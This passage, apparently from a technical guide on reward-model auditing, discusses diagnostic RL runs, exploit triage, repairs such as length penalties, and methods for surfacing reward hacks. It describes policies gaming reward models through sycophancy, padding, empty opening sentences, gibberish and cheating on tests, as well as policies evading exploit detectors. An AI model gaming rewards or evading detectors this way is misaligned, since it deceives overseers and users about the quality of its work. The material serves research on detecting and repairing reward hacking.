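This calculation assumes that rephrasing has no effect of its own on reward. If GPT-4o's wording tends to score slightly lower than the policy's on any solution, part of the 0.169 doesn't come from what the policy learned. Rephrasing the base policy's solutions would test this, but the comparison doesn't include that step. If rephrasing changed the base solutions' average reward by e, the share due to style would be (0.169 + e)/0.395.

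| Effect of rephrasing on the base policy's solutions | Share of the gain due to style |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 17% |
| −0.05 | 30% |
| −0.02 | 38% |
| 0 | 43% |
| +0.05 | 55% |

The best available estimate of e is −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across solutions. Tiwari and colleagues measured it on ordinary solutions from a separate benchmark, using the 7-billion-parameter version of the Skywork model. The policy had trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which may be more sensitive to wording. When the researchers appended 100 optimized tokens to flawed solutions, the smaller model's average reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95, while the larger model's rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The correction of 38% is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

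Rephrasing must also leave the mathematics unchanged. In their benchmark, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check that each rephrased solution kept the same operations, results and conclusion. Keeping these the same is harder for wrong solutions, which made up nearly all of this policy's output, because a rewriter might repair a bad step or state an error so plainly that the reward model detects it. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reducing reward models' reliance on superficial features, uses stricter checks for mathematics and code because small edits can change whether an answer is correct. One of its checks rejects edits that change the numbers, and a program could easily apply the same check to rephrased solutions.

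The third assumption is that rephrasing removes all of the style and nothing else. Rephrasing keeps the number of steps, the order of the argument and most of the length. If the policy learned that longer solutions score higher, that part of the gain would survive and count as content. Accuracy never rose above 4% in the training run, so very little of the 0.226 can reflect better mathematics. The 43% therefore estimates how much of the reward depended on the exact wording, not how much was undeserved, which was probably nearly all of it.

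The test still shows that a measured bias can depend on which solutions are rephrased. Rephrasing ordinary solutions barely changed their rewards, but rephrasing the optimized policy's solutions lowered their rewards about eight times as much. An auditor who tested only ordinary solutions would have concluded that the Skywork models were insensitive to style.

### When the judge shares the bias

If the judge shares the reward model's bias, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the audit will count the bias as a legitimate preference, no matter how many pairs it uses.

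Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) with people on the same counterfactual pairs. They used double rewrites to vary length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. The judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. The judges also favored vague answers considerably more than people did. Newer judges may do better, but an auditor should check whether they do.

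On flattery, the four reward models in the study matched human preferences more closely than the judges did, so a judge can be a worse guide to those preferences than the reward model it is supposed to check. A human vote wouldn't settle every case either. People were evenly split on flattery, and by the rule above, a feature that half of people like is not a bias, even if it misleads them.

Sometimes the judge and the reward model agree because both are right. The reward models in the study scored answers with lists higher 89.5% of the time, and people mostly preferred them too, so a high R(A) for lists on these prompts is not by itself a fault.

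Wang and colleagues expect their choice of judge to matter little, because the examples they print look clearly worse to a human reader. This argument is convincing for triple spaces, which had a win rate of 2%, but less so for opening an answer with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias", which won 36% to 41% of comparisons. A slightly different judge might have put that rate above 50%.

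The practical check is to have people compare a sample of the same pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a win rate near 0.5 is about 5 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to confirm a result like 0.16 but not one like 0.45. Using a judge from a different model family than the one that labeled the reward model's training data also helps, because a judge from the same family could easily share the reward model's biases. To assess invented details and confident errors, both the judge and the human raters need the correct answer.

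## Triage of the exploits a run finds

A long diagnostic run may produce dozens of exploits, and developers won't have time to fix them all. In triage, they rank the exploits by how much damage each would probably do in the model they plan to release, then assign a response to each. The strangest outputs tend to come from the end of the run, after the model has drifted much further than it would be allowed to in a production run, so they are a poor guide to what to fix first.

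### Six questions

Once the researcher has ruled out training bugs and confirmed that a feature earns the reward, there are six questions to ask about the exploit:

1. Does it recur across seeds?
2. Is the output worse by the gold measure?
3. Does it appear within the planned KL budget?
4. How common is it at that budget?
5. How harmful is a single instance?
6. Can developers fix it?

An exploit that appears with only one seed should stay on the list, though with a lower priority, because the production run will be another random draw and the exploit could appear there too. If it appeared in one of five runs, the 95% confidence interval for its chance of appearing in another run is about 1% to 72%.

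For the second question, the gold measure must not share the reward model's bias, or flattery, for example, will pass as an improvement.

The KL budget is an average over prompts, so drift can be much larger on some of them. A policy that has drifted 60 nats on 5% of prompts and 9.5 nats on the rest averages about 12 nats. An exploit with an onset of 45 nats could therefore appear on a few prompts even if the run stays within a budget of 12. To estimate how common an exploit would be, the researcher should count it at the checkpoint nearest the budget, on prompts like those of the planned deployment.

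No formula can determine how harmful an exploit is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts exploits into four levels: surface features such as padding and flattery, faked reasoning, manipulation of the judge, and tampering with tests or tools. The levels help in deciding which checks to trust, since test results are worthless if the policy has rewritten the tests. But they classify exploits by how they work rather than by how much harm they do. Flattery is on the lowest level, yet it could easily do more damage than a rewritten test if it encourages an angry user to quit their job.

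The number of users matters too. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in April 2025, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, an exploit in 0.1% of conversations would affect 500,000 people a week. A rare exploit can therefore deserve high priority if each instance is serious.

Whether developers can fix an exploit depends on its cause. For rewards based on lists of criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues separate two causes. If the training judge marks a criterion as met and stronger judges disagree, a better judge may be enough. If strong judges favor a response when they use the criteria, but judges without the criteria rate it worse overall, the criteria need to change. Preference data have a similar problem. If labelers prefer the exploit, more labels from the same people will only strengthen the bias.

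### An example with a budget of 12 nats

Suppose developers plan to let a production run drift 12 nats, and a diagnostic run that drifts 60 nats finds three exploits. The harm scores are invented and run from 1 for a mildly worse answer to 10 for a harmful or useless one.

| Exploit (invented data) | Onset | Share of outputs | Harm per output | Expected harm at 12 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery that endorses users' mistakes | 8 nats | 20% at 12 nats | 10 | 2.0 |
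| Excess length | 4 nats | 60% at 12 nats | 1 | 0.6 |
| Repetition loops | 45 nats | 95% at 60 nats, none at 12 | 10 | 0 |

Flattery ranks first, length second and repetition loops last. The loops rank last even though they ruin 95% of the final checkpoint's outputs, because training of the planned model should stop long before it learns them.

The order doesn't depend much on the exact harm scores. Excess length is three times as common as flattery, so flattery ranks first if a flattering answer does more than three times as much harm as an overlong one. The loops rank last even allowing for sampling error. If none appear in 500 outputs at 12 nats, the 95% upper limit on their rate is about 0.6%, so their expected harm is at most 0.06. Users would also recognize a loop as a failure at once, whereas flattery can mislead them.

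The researcher should still keep the loops on the list, because production runs sometimes drift much further than planned. Two of Huang and colleagues' summarization runs reached about 50 and 85 nats with an ordinary KL penalty, and a production run that went that far would pass the point where the loops begin.

### Choosing a response

| Action | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add preference data | The training pairs lack examples that contradict the bias | The new pairs may teach another bias |
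| Change the reward | A program or judge can measure the feature | The policy may find another way to earn reward |
| Stop earlier | The exploit has a late onset | The model loses some real improvement |
| Monitor | The exploit is rare or late, and easy to detect | The monitor may miss variants |
| Record a regression test | Any confirmed exploit | The test covers only the known form |

Stopping earlier may reduce the gold reward only slightly. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with the illustrative constants α = 1 and β = 0.4, gold reward peaks at about 20 nats. It is 1.74 at 12 nats and 1.62 at 7 nats, so stopping at 7 nats instead of 12, just before flattery begins, would lose only about 7% of the improvement. Stopping at 4 nats to avoid excess length as well would lose 17%, which is probably too much for a mild problem.

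New preference data could include pairs in which a plain correction beats a flattering answer. But changing the data can also make the reward model worse. Lamparth and colleagues describe patterning, a 2026 method that changes how much weight each preference pair has in training. The retrained reward model's score on one set of safety comparisons fell by 44 percentage points. The method's developers traced the drop to the reduced weight it had given pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal.

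Developers can change the reward by subtracting points for a feature such as length, or by penalizing any response that a detector flags. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares detector-based penalties with other repairs, including in an environment that partly rewards sycophancy. With the best repairs, policies performed about as well as those trained where the exploit was impossible, without a significant increase in exploitation. But detectors made mistakes and results varied between runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that a repair works.

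A regression test stores the prompts and counterfactual pairs that revealed an exploit. Before using a new reward model, developers check that it doesn't score the responses with the exploit above the plain versions. This takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to leave out any confirmed exploit.

In the example, the developers might add preference data against flattery and stop at 7 nats until they have repaired the reward model. They might accept the extra length for now. A program that counts repeated phrases and halts the run if they become common would be enough for the loops.

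### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Penalizing length had side effects in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues mentioned earlier, even though it seems like one of the safest repairs because length is easy to measure. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps against a frozen Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points from each score for every 100 tokens in the response. They tested λ at 0, 4 and 8, with four seeds for each value. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens reduces the penalty by about 2.7 points.

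They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. The policies also stated the probability that each of their TriviaQA answers was correct. The last row of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

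| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers rated above wrong ones | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed much, so ordinary reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

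Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that repairing one bias pushes the policy toward another. They suggest that a length penalty discourages the extra words that express doubt, to which reward models already tend to give lower scores.

That explanation is plausible, but the drop in accuracy is clearer than the shift toward confidence. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest penalty. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, and they didn't count refusals, which could also lower accuracy. They used only one policy,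 one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The same kind of penalty had a different side effect in a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite. The experiment used the penalty with PPO on three other models. The policy's win rate still fell late in training, and the remaining exploit was overcautious refusal. Miao and colleagues gave only examples of this and did not compare refusal rates with an unpenalized run. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a length penalty always leads to overconfidence.

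### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses, which Lamparth and colleagues call the audit distribution. These checks might measure how often the model agrees with labelers, or whether its scores still correlate with length, but they don't involve training a policy.

Training a policy on the repaired reward can have four main outcomes, depending on how true quality and other unwanted features change. In a successful repair, quality rises and the other unwanted features stay the same. In a contaminated success, quality rises but another unwanted feature also changes. In bias substitution, another unwanted feature changes and quality doesn't improve. In overcorrection, quality falls, perhaps because the repair removed something useful, and the other unwanted features stay the same.

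Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every response in the set. Their proof uses a simple case. Each response has three normally distributed features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three, though only quality matters. The repair removes length from the sum.

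The three features are uncorrelated in the audit distribution. The proof varies only the reference policy and holds that distribution, the reward model, the repair and the KL coefficient β fixed, so every audit score stays the same.

For normally distributed features, optimization shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −Cov(length, confidence)/β and average quality by −Cov(length, quality)/β. With β = 1 and each feature's variance at 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

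| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference policy's shorter responses tend to be more confident and slightly worse. Once length no longer earns reward, the policy writes shorter responses, so its responses also become more confident and lower in quality. The audit responses don't have those correlations, so they can't be used to predict this change.

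The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, which makes confidence fall. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an unwanted feature as redirection, even a decrease. The table reverses the sign to match their experiment, and the proof holds for either sign.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models guided best-of-n and 0.61 with how well they guided PPO. So audit scores are informative, but not enough to certify a particular repair.

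There is an exception when the audit responses come from the reference policy and β is known. The researcher can then weight the responses by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do, as in the β sweep without training. This estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses the reference policy rarely produces, as happens in a long diagnostic run.

### What published repairs report

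A second theorem establishes what evidence would be enough. The researcher needs the policies trained before and after the repair, the change in true quality between them, and the change in each unwanted feature that the repair didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this evidence in 30 published works on reducing reward-model biases and found that none reported all of it.

In five of the 30, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another 12 evaluated policies and reported an improvement, but didn't report how a stated list of other biases changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured the optimized policy's confidence, although that was the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment.

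Lamparth and colleagues tested two published methods for removing length bias on five reward models. Each model then picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt. One method adjusts the scores to remove their overall trend with length. On general user requests, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 with all prompts pooled, but among responses to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

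Best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, so only the correlation within prompts affects its choices. For one reward model, accuracy on GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other method removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. On general requests, it improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models and lowered it for the fifth. Repairs can work, but developers have to optimize against the repaired model to find out whether theirs did.

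### Testing a repair with a new run

A repair therefore needs a new diagnostic run. The researcher freezes the repaired reward model and optimizes against it from the same reference policy, with the same prompts and several seeds. The comparison should cover gold reward, the targeted exploit and other unwanted features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest best-of-n or a short training run, which is a good first check. But if the original exploit began at 8 nats, the new run should go well past 8 to show whether the repair removed the exploit or only delayed it.

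The researcher should compare the two runs at equal KL divergence as well as at equal β, because a repair that shrinks the scores has the same effect as raising β. The exploit may then seem to have disappeared only because the policy hasn't drifted far enough to find it. Reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the repair makes the shrinkage easy to spot.

If quality falls, the developers can try weaker versions of the repair, such as subtracting half the original penalty. If one raises quality above the unrepaired level, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developers need a different repair.

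Lamparth and colleagues also recommend a second reference policy from a different family, since their proof gets four outcomes by changing only the reference policy. Even then, the researcher can claim only that the repair caused no substitution among the measured features. Rerunning the automatic comparison of outputs is therefore worthwhile, because it could catch a new exploit that nobody has listed.

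### OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic GPT-4o

Before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o that Lambert discusses, OpenAI had to weigh good test results and a successful user trial against the doubts of some expert testers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those testers were concerned about tone and style but hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

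The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial then measured thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage, so it couldn't serve as an independent gold measure for a reward built from the same kind of approval. The expert testers' judgment was more independent, though it would have been hard to block a release over a vague sense that something was wrong.

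OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. That fits the length-penalty result, in which changing one part of the reward had effects that a narrow test would miss. OpenAI doesn't mention a diagnostic run against the full combination of rewards in either of its accounts.

OpenAI says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticized that account as thin, but compared OpenAI's later, longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage.

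Before this, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI said it would now also treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let users opt into an early trial and give feedback. Under this policy, a serious enough harm can outweigh good average scores in triage.

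### Other developers' practice

No other developer appears to have published a procedure for ranking the exploits of its reward models, and there doesn't seem to be a published standard. Safety testing in general isn't standardized either. Ulurmak and Kurban examined ten leading models and found no single protocol covering several aspects of safety that developers had applied consistently across them. Organizations differed in the threats they considered, the number of attempts they allowed and the judges they used.

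Without a standard, developers have to set their own thresholds. Before the diagnostic run, it's best to write down the KL budget, the rate at which a mild exploit requires action, and the kinds of harm that block a release however rarely they occur. If developers wait until a model is ready to launch, they will be under pressure to choose thresholds that it passes.

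## What a run can miss and how to widen the search

A single training run usually finds few exploits. Once the policy learns a reliable way to score highly, nearly all its outputs use it, so the run rarely produces outputs that trigger the reward model's other errors.

### Why one run settles on few exploits

Suppose 2% of the starting policy's responses contain exploit A, 1% contain exploit B, and responses with either exploit score 1 point higher than the rest. The closed-form optimum keeps this two-to-one ratio, so at a low β about two thirds of responses would contain A and one third would contain B.

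Training can end up somewhere quite different. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, each kind of response has its own adjustable number θ, and its probability p is proportional to exp(θ). Each update changes θ in proportion to

p · (r − average r)

where r is the score for that kind of response. A and B have the same score, but θ rises twice as fast for A at first because the policy writes A twice as often. That makes A more common still, and the gap widens. By the time ordinary responses have fallen to 1%, A makes up 97% of responses and B only 1.9%. An auditor would report A and probably miss B, although the reward model overrates both equally.

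*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) shows a similar collapse in real text. The researchers built a model that answered database questions in five styles, trained it with GRPO and the usual KL penalty, and sampled 32 answers to each question. Most of the answers were in a single style. A forward KL penalty preserved much more of the variety.

The usual penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a style that the policy has stopped writing barely affects it. If five styles start at 20% each and four of them fall to 0.1% each, the divergence is 1.58 nats. If those four fall to one in a million each, it is only 1.61. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, and the same change raises it from 3.9 to 9.4 nats.

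Diagnostic runs probably lose more diversity because they use little or no KL penalty. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), diversity kept falling without a penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with a penalty, the optimal policy gives every possible response some probability. This is little help to an auditor, since a run is very unlikely to sample a response with a probability of one in a billion.

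### Seeds, prompts and judges

In the example, A had a head start, but a lucky early batch could give B the head start instead. If an exploit takes over in one run out of five, running five seeds gives a 67% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% takes 14 seeds.

The overlap between runs gives a rough estimate of how many exploits are still missing. Suppose five runs find 12 exploits, six of them in only one run and three in exactly two. A formula that ecologists use to estimate unseen species gives (4/5) · 6²/(2 · 3), or about five more exploits that runs of the same kind could find. This estimate tends to be low, and it doesn't cover exploits that need different prompts or a different starting policy.

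Some biases appear only on certain prompts. Wang and colleagues, who found the triple-spacing bias, also tested the same reward model for seven formatting preferences. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, it favored only bold type. On 64 requests for everyday how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. The order of the prompts matters too. Deng and colleagues found that going from easy problems to hard ones made cheating worse.

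Deng and colleagues also tried to replace repeated runs with a simulator. It tracks the probabilities of a correct, cheating or other response to each prompt, and learns from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model how these probabilities change. Its predictions of the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from using five real runs. The simulator could help choose settings for an audit, but it can't discover an exploit because someone has to define the cheating category first.

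More runs won't reveal an exploit if the gold measure makes the same mistake as the reward model. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write bad responses that a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model overrates. The share of these failures confirmed was 83% with human annotators, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and only 24% with Llama 3 405B. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because a language model's judgment counted as confirmation only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped. Even so, an auditor who relied on Llama would have dismissed most of what the search found.

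### What cheaper tests catch

Training many policies is expensive, so a developer might prefer to edit existing responses and see whether the scores change. Tiwari and colleagues tested two process reward models this way, using eight kinds of edit. Rewording, adding words, removing words and reordering a step don't change the mathematics, and on average these four edits lowered the scores by only 0.01 to 0.04.

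The edits suggest that the graders ignore style, yet the researchers estimate that style accounted for 43% of a trained policy's gain in reward. This doesn't establish that training a policy finds exploits that editing misses, because the two results come from different graders. The edits tested the 7-billion-parameter Skywork grader, while the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The smaller grader was far more easily fooled by optimized strings of tokens, so it might have failed the editing test too.

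The Qwen grader allows a fairer comparison because every test used the same 7-billion-parameter model. Its average score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. Optimized strings of 100 tokens also failed as an attack, lowering the average score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. However, a policy beat the same grader with one empty opening sentence.

None of the eight edits deletes the solution, so none of them could have caught this exploit. The one hint was that removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07, which suggests that the grader hardly checks whether a solution answers anything. An auditor could have tested an empty solution in seconds, but static tests depend on someone thinking of the right test first. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't always predict what training will produce.

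### Searching the reward model directly

Wang and colleagues argue for searching the reward model itself for biases, without training a policy, so that developers can fix them earlier. Their method needs only responses and scores, and its main expense is calls to the judge. It can also find biases, such as triple spacing, that a training run might never sample.

Three known biases were planted in a reward model to test what the search would miss. The language model that proposes features often suggested the right one even when the planted bias was small compared with the noise. It did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled responses had the feature. With only ten trials per condition, these results are rough, but they suggest a direct search also has trouble with rare features, at least before it starts trying variations.

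A direct search can find good responses that the reward model scores too low. A training run can't find these errors because the policy being trained learns to avoid low-scoring responses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) looks for them by building a response one token at a time. A policy that matches the preference data proposes likely next tokens, and the search picks the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent.

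To find bad responses that score high, Pathmanathan and Huang reverse the procedure and use a policy trained on flipped preferences. Random edits and prompted rewrites worked about as well here, so the method's advantage is smaller for the errors a diagnostic run looks for. The method finds examples without explaining them, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim it can find every failure.

Direct search is a sensible first step because it can start before there is a policy to train. But a training run shows more directly which biases a policy learns to exploit, and it can find an exploit like the empty opening sentence without anyone suggesting it first.

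### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues measured how well plain overoptimization works as a search. In a synthetic setup like that of Gao and colleagues, they trained a policy for 150 steps, three times the number that was best for gold reward. They counted a success when the proxy and the gold model ranked two responses in opposite orders. The search succeeded on only about 8% of prompts. The policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

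Their own method, with four attempts per prompt, succeeded at least 99% of the time. It adds a second reward model and gives the policy this reward:

- r₁ − λ · r₂, if r₁ is above the starting policy's average for the prompt
- r₁ − C, otherwise

Here r₁ is the target reward model's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and C is large enough that the second case always gives a lower reward. They tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 10, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 3 and 1 gets −7. This pushes the policy toward text on which the two models disagree sharply.

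On three leading reward models, human annotators confirmed 79% to 100% of these attacks, compared with 18% to 24% for plain overoptimization. Each model had a different weakness. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model rewarded long text with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter one rewarded text without punctuation.

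These percentages don't measure the variety of failures, so a policy that used one trick on every prompt would still score 100%. Also, 150 steps is short for a diagnostic run, so the 8% may well understate what a longer run would find. The method also steers the policy away from any bias that the two reward models share. If both overrate padding, for example, a padded answer that scores 3 on each gets a reward of −27. Bukharin and colleagues list these shared errors as a limitation.

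### Rewarding variety

Another option is to reward the policy for writing different kinds of response. The simplest way is an entropy bonus, which increases the reward when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. This may not be enough. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites work by Eysenbach and Levine in which such a bonus failed to prevent collapse once a policy was confident in a poor solution.

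*Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a bonus based on the policy's internal activations. It reduces each response to a vector h of 256 numbers and computes a leverage score, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ measures how well the responses to that prompt cover each direction. Suppose 15 of 16 responses have the same vector and the last points in an unrelated direction. In a simple version where every vector has length 1 and each direction's coverage starts at 1, the 15 score about 0.06 each and the last scores 0.5.

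Policies can exploit these bonuses too. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a policy rewarded for variety and correct final answers learned to solve an arithmetic problem and then add random text. When the researchers scaled the bonus by the response's similarity to the prompt, the policy added text superficially related to the prompt. They didn't see such padding with reward models that scored the whole response. But if a reward model tolerates gibberish, as the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model did, a policy might make one exploit count as several by adding different random endings.

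*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps its diversity bonus and gives it only for correct answers. An auditor is looking for bad answers, so it would make more sense to give the bonus only when the proxy score is above the starting policy's average.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus to correct reasoning that is unlikely under a frozen reference model, and argues that comparing against the current policy would make the target drift. But in an audit, an exploit that appears in 97% of responses is still unlikely under the frozen reference model, so it keeps earning the bonus. Comparing new responses with exploits from earlier runs would avoid this.

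*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* changes the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards, so exploits worth 5 and 4 points would appear in a ratio of five to four. With open-ended text, it is hard to decide which responses count as the same outcome. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead optimizes against a distribution of reward functions. That would make an audit of one frozen reward model harder to interpret, because an exploit might belong to any of the functions. These methods are mostly meant to produce better or more varied answers, so it is only a guess that they would help find exploits.

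### Penalizing a known exploit and rerunning

A simpler way to find exploits beyond the first is to penalize the first one and train again from the reference policy. If a detector f returns 1 for responses with the exploit and 0 for others, the new reward is r − c · f, with c larger than the exploit's lead in score. In the earlier example, subtracting 2 points from A leaves B as the only way to increase the reward, so the policy learns B instead. Because the reward model's weights stay frozen, the researcher can rescore any new exploit with the original model and add it to the same list.

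The policy may learn to evade the detector instead of stopping the exploit, perhaps by flattering users in words that the detector misses. Such variants show how broad the reward model's bias is, but several of an auditor's runs could find only versions of the same flattery.

Bukharin and colleagues repaired the reward model between runs. They added about 1,000 pairs in which an ordinary response beats an adversarial one, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They found that adding more adversarial examples made the resulting policies worse, and suspect the examples weren't varied enough. The repairs may therefore have fixed only the few exploits that this attack could find. The two rounds took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

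### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues use a detector that keeps learning while the policy trains. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, trains two networks against one frozen reward model. The Hacker is a language model that starts from the reference policy. The Auditor, which is the detector, is a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations for a response to estimate the probability, q, that the response is genuinely good.

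The Hacker maximizes

E[ r(x, y) + λ · log q(x, y) ] − β · KL(Hacker, reference policy)

with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1. A response with a q of 0.9 loses about 0.05 points, while one with a q of 0.1 loses 1.15. The Hacker therefore gains most from exploits that the Auditor can't yet detect.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The Hacker answers a batch of prompts, and the frozen reward model scores the answers.
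2. PPO updates the Hacker, using a slow-moving average of the Auditor's weights to keep the target stable.
3. A buffer of 1,000 responses stores those that scored highly and fooled the Auditor. When it is full, the ones that the Auditor now detects easily make way for new ones.
4. The Auditor learns to separate labelers' preferred responses from the Hacker's new and stored ones.

The Auditor trains once for every five Hacker updates during the first 200 steps. After that, it trains only while the Hacker is fooling it, so that neither gets too far ahead. The stored responses keep the Auditor from forgetting old exploits.

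The finished Auditor can then guide ordinary training by multiplying each score by q^γ, with γ at 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.61 if q is 0.82 and 0.03 if q is 0.19. The scores must be positive, because a score of −2 with a q of 0.19 would rise to −0.07, and a policy could gain by producing outputs that look like exploits.

Those values of q are the Auditor's averages for the genuine responses and exploits that GPT-4 also rated. The separation is wider than GPT-4's, but it may be partly an artefact of the training labels. Every Hacker response counts as an exploit and every preferred response from the data counts as genuine, so the Auditor could do well by recognizing the Hacker's style.

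An Auditor trained to detect one exploit could also detect some others. One trained on sycophancy scored 0.82 on sycophancy and 0.77 on excess length, but only 0.58 on cheating in programming tests. The score is the probability that the Auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.5.

The exploits themselves also carried over. The table shows how often each appeared after training on one task or on all three.

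| Training task | Sycophancy | Excess length | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 8.1% | 4.2% |
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Excess length | 41.8% | 52.3% | 22.6% |
| Cheating on tests | 58.7% | 31.4% | 61.3% |
| All three | 68.9% | 78.1% | 59.7% |

If training on programming tests alone does make a policy more sycophantic, a narrow run can reveal bad habits on unrelated prompts. In that case, the reward model doesn't necessarily favor every habit seen after training.

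This is one preprint, with one 7-billion-parameter policy and three seeds, and its tables don't fully match its text. The text reports more exploitation after training on all three tasks than after any single task, but the table supports this only for length. The Hacker's rates of 72.4% for sycophancy and 61.3% for cheating are also identical to those in the main results for ordinary PPO, which had no Auditor to evade, so it is unclear which policies the table describes.

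The experiments track only three known exploits, and they don't compare how many distinct exploits the Hacker and a plain run find. The listed training time was about 72 hours on eight GPUs. With that budget, an auditor might do as well by running several ordinary policies and penalizing the exploits each one finds.
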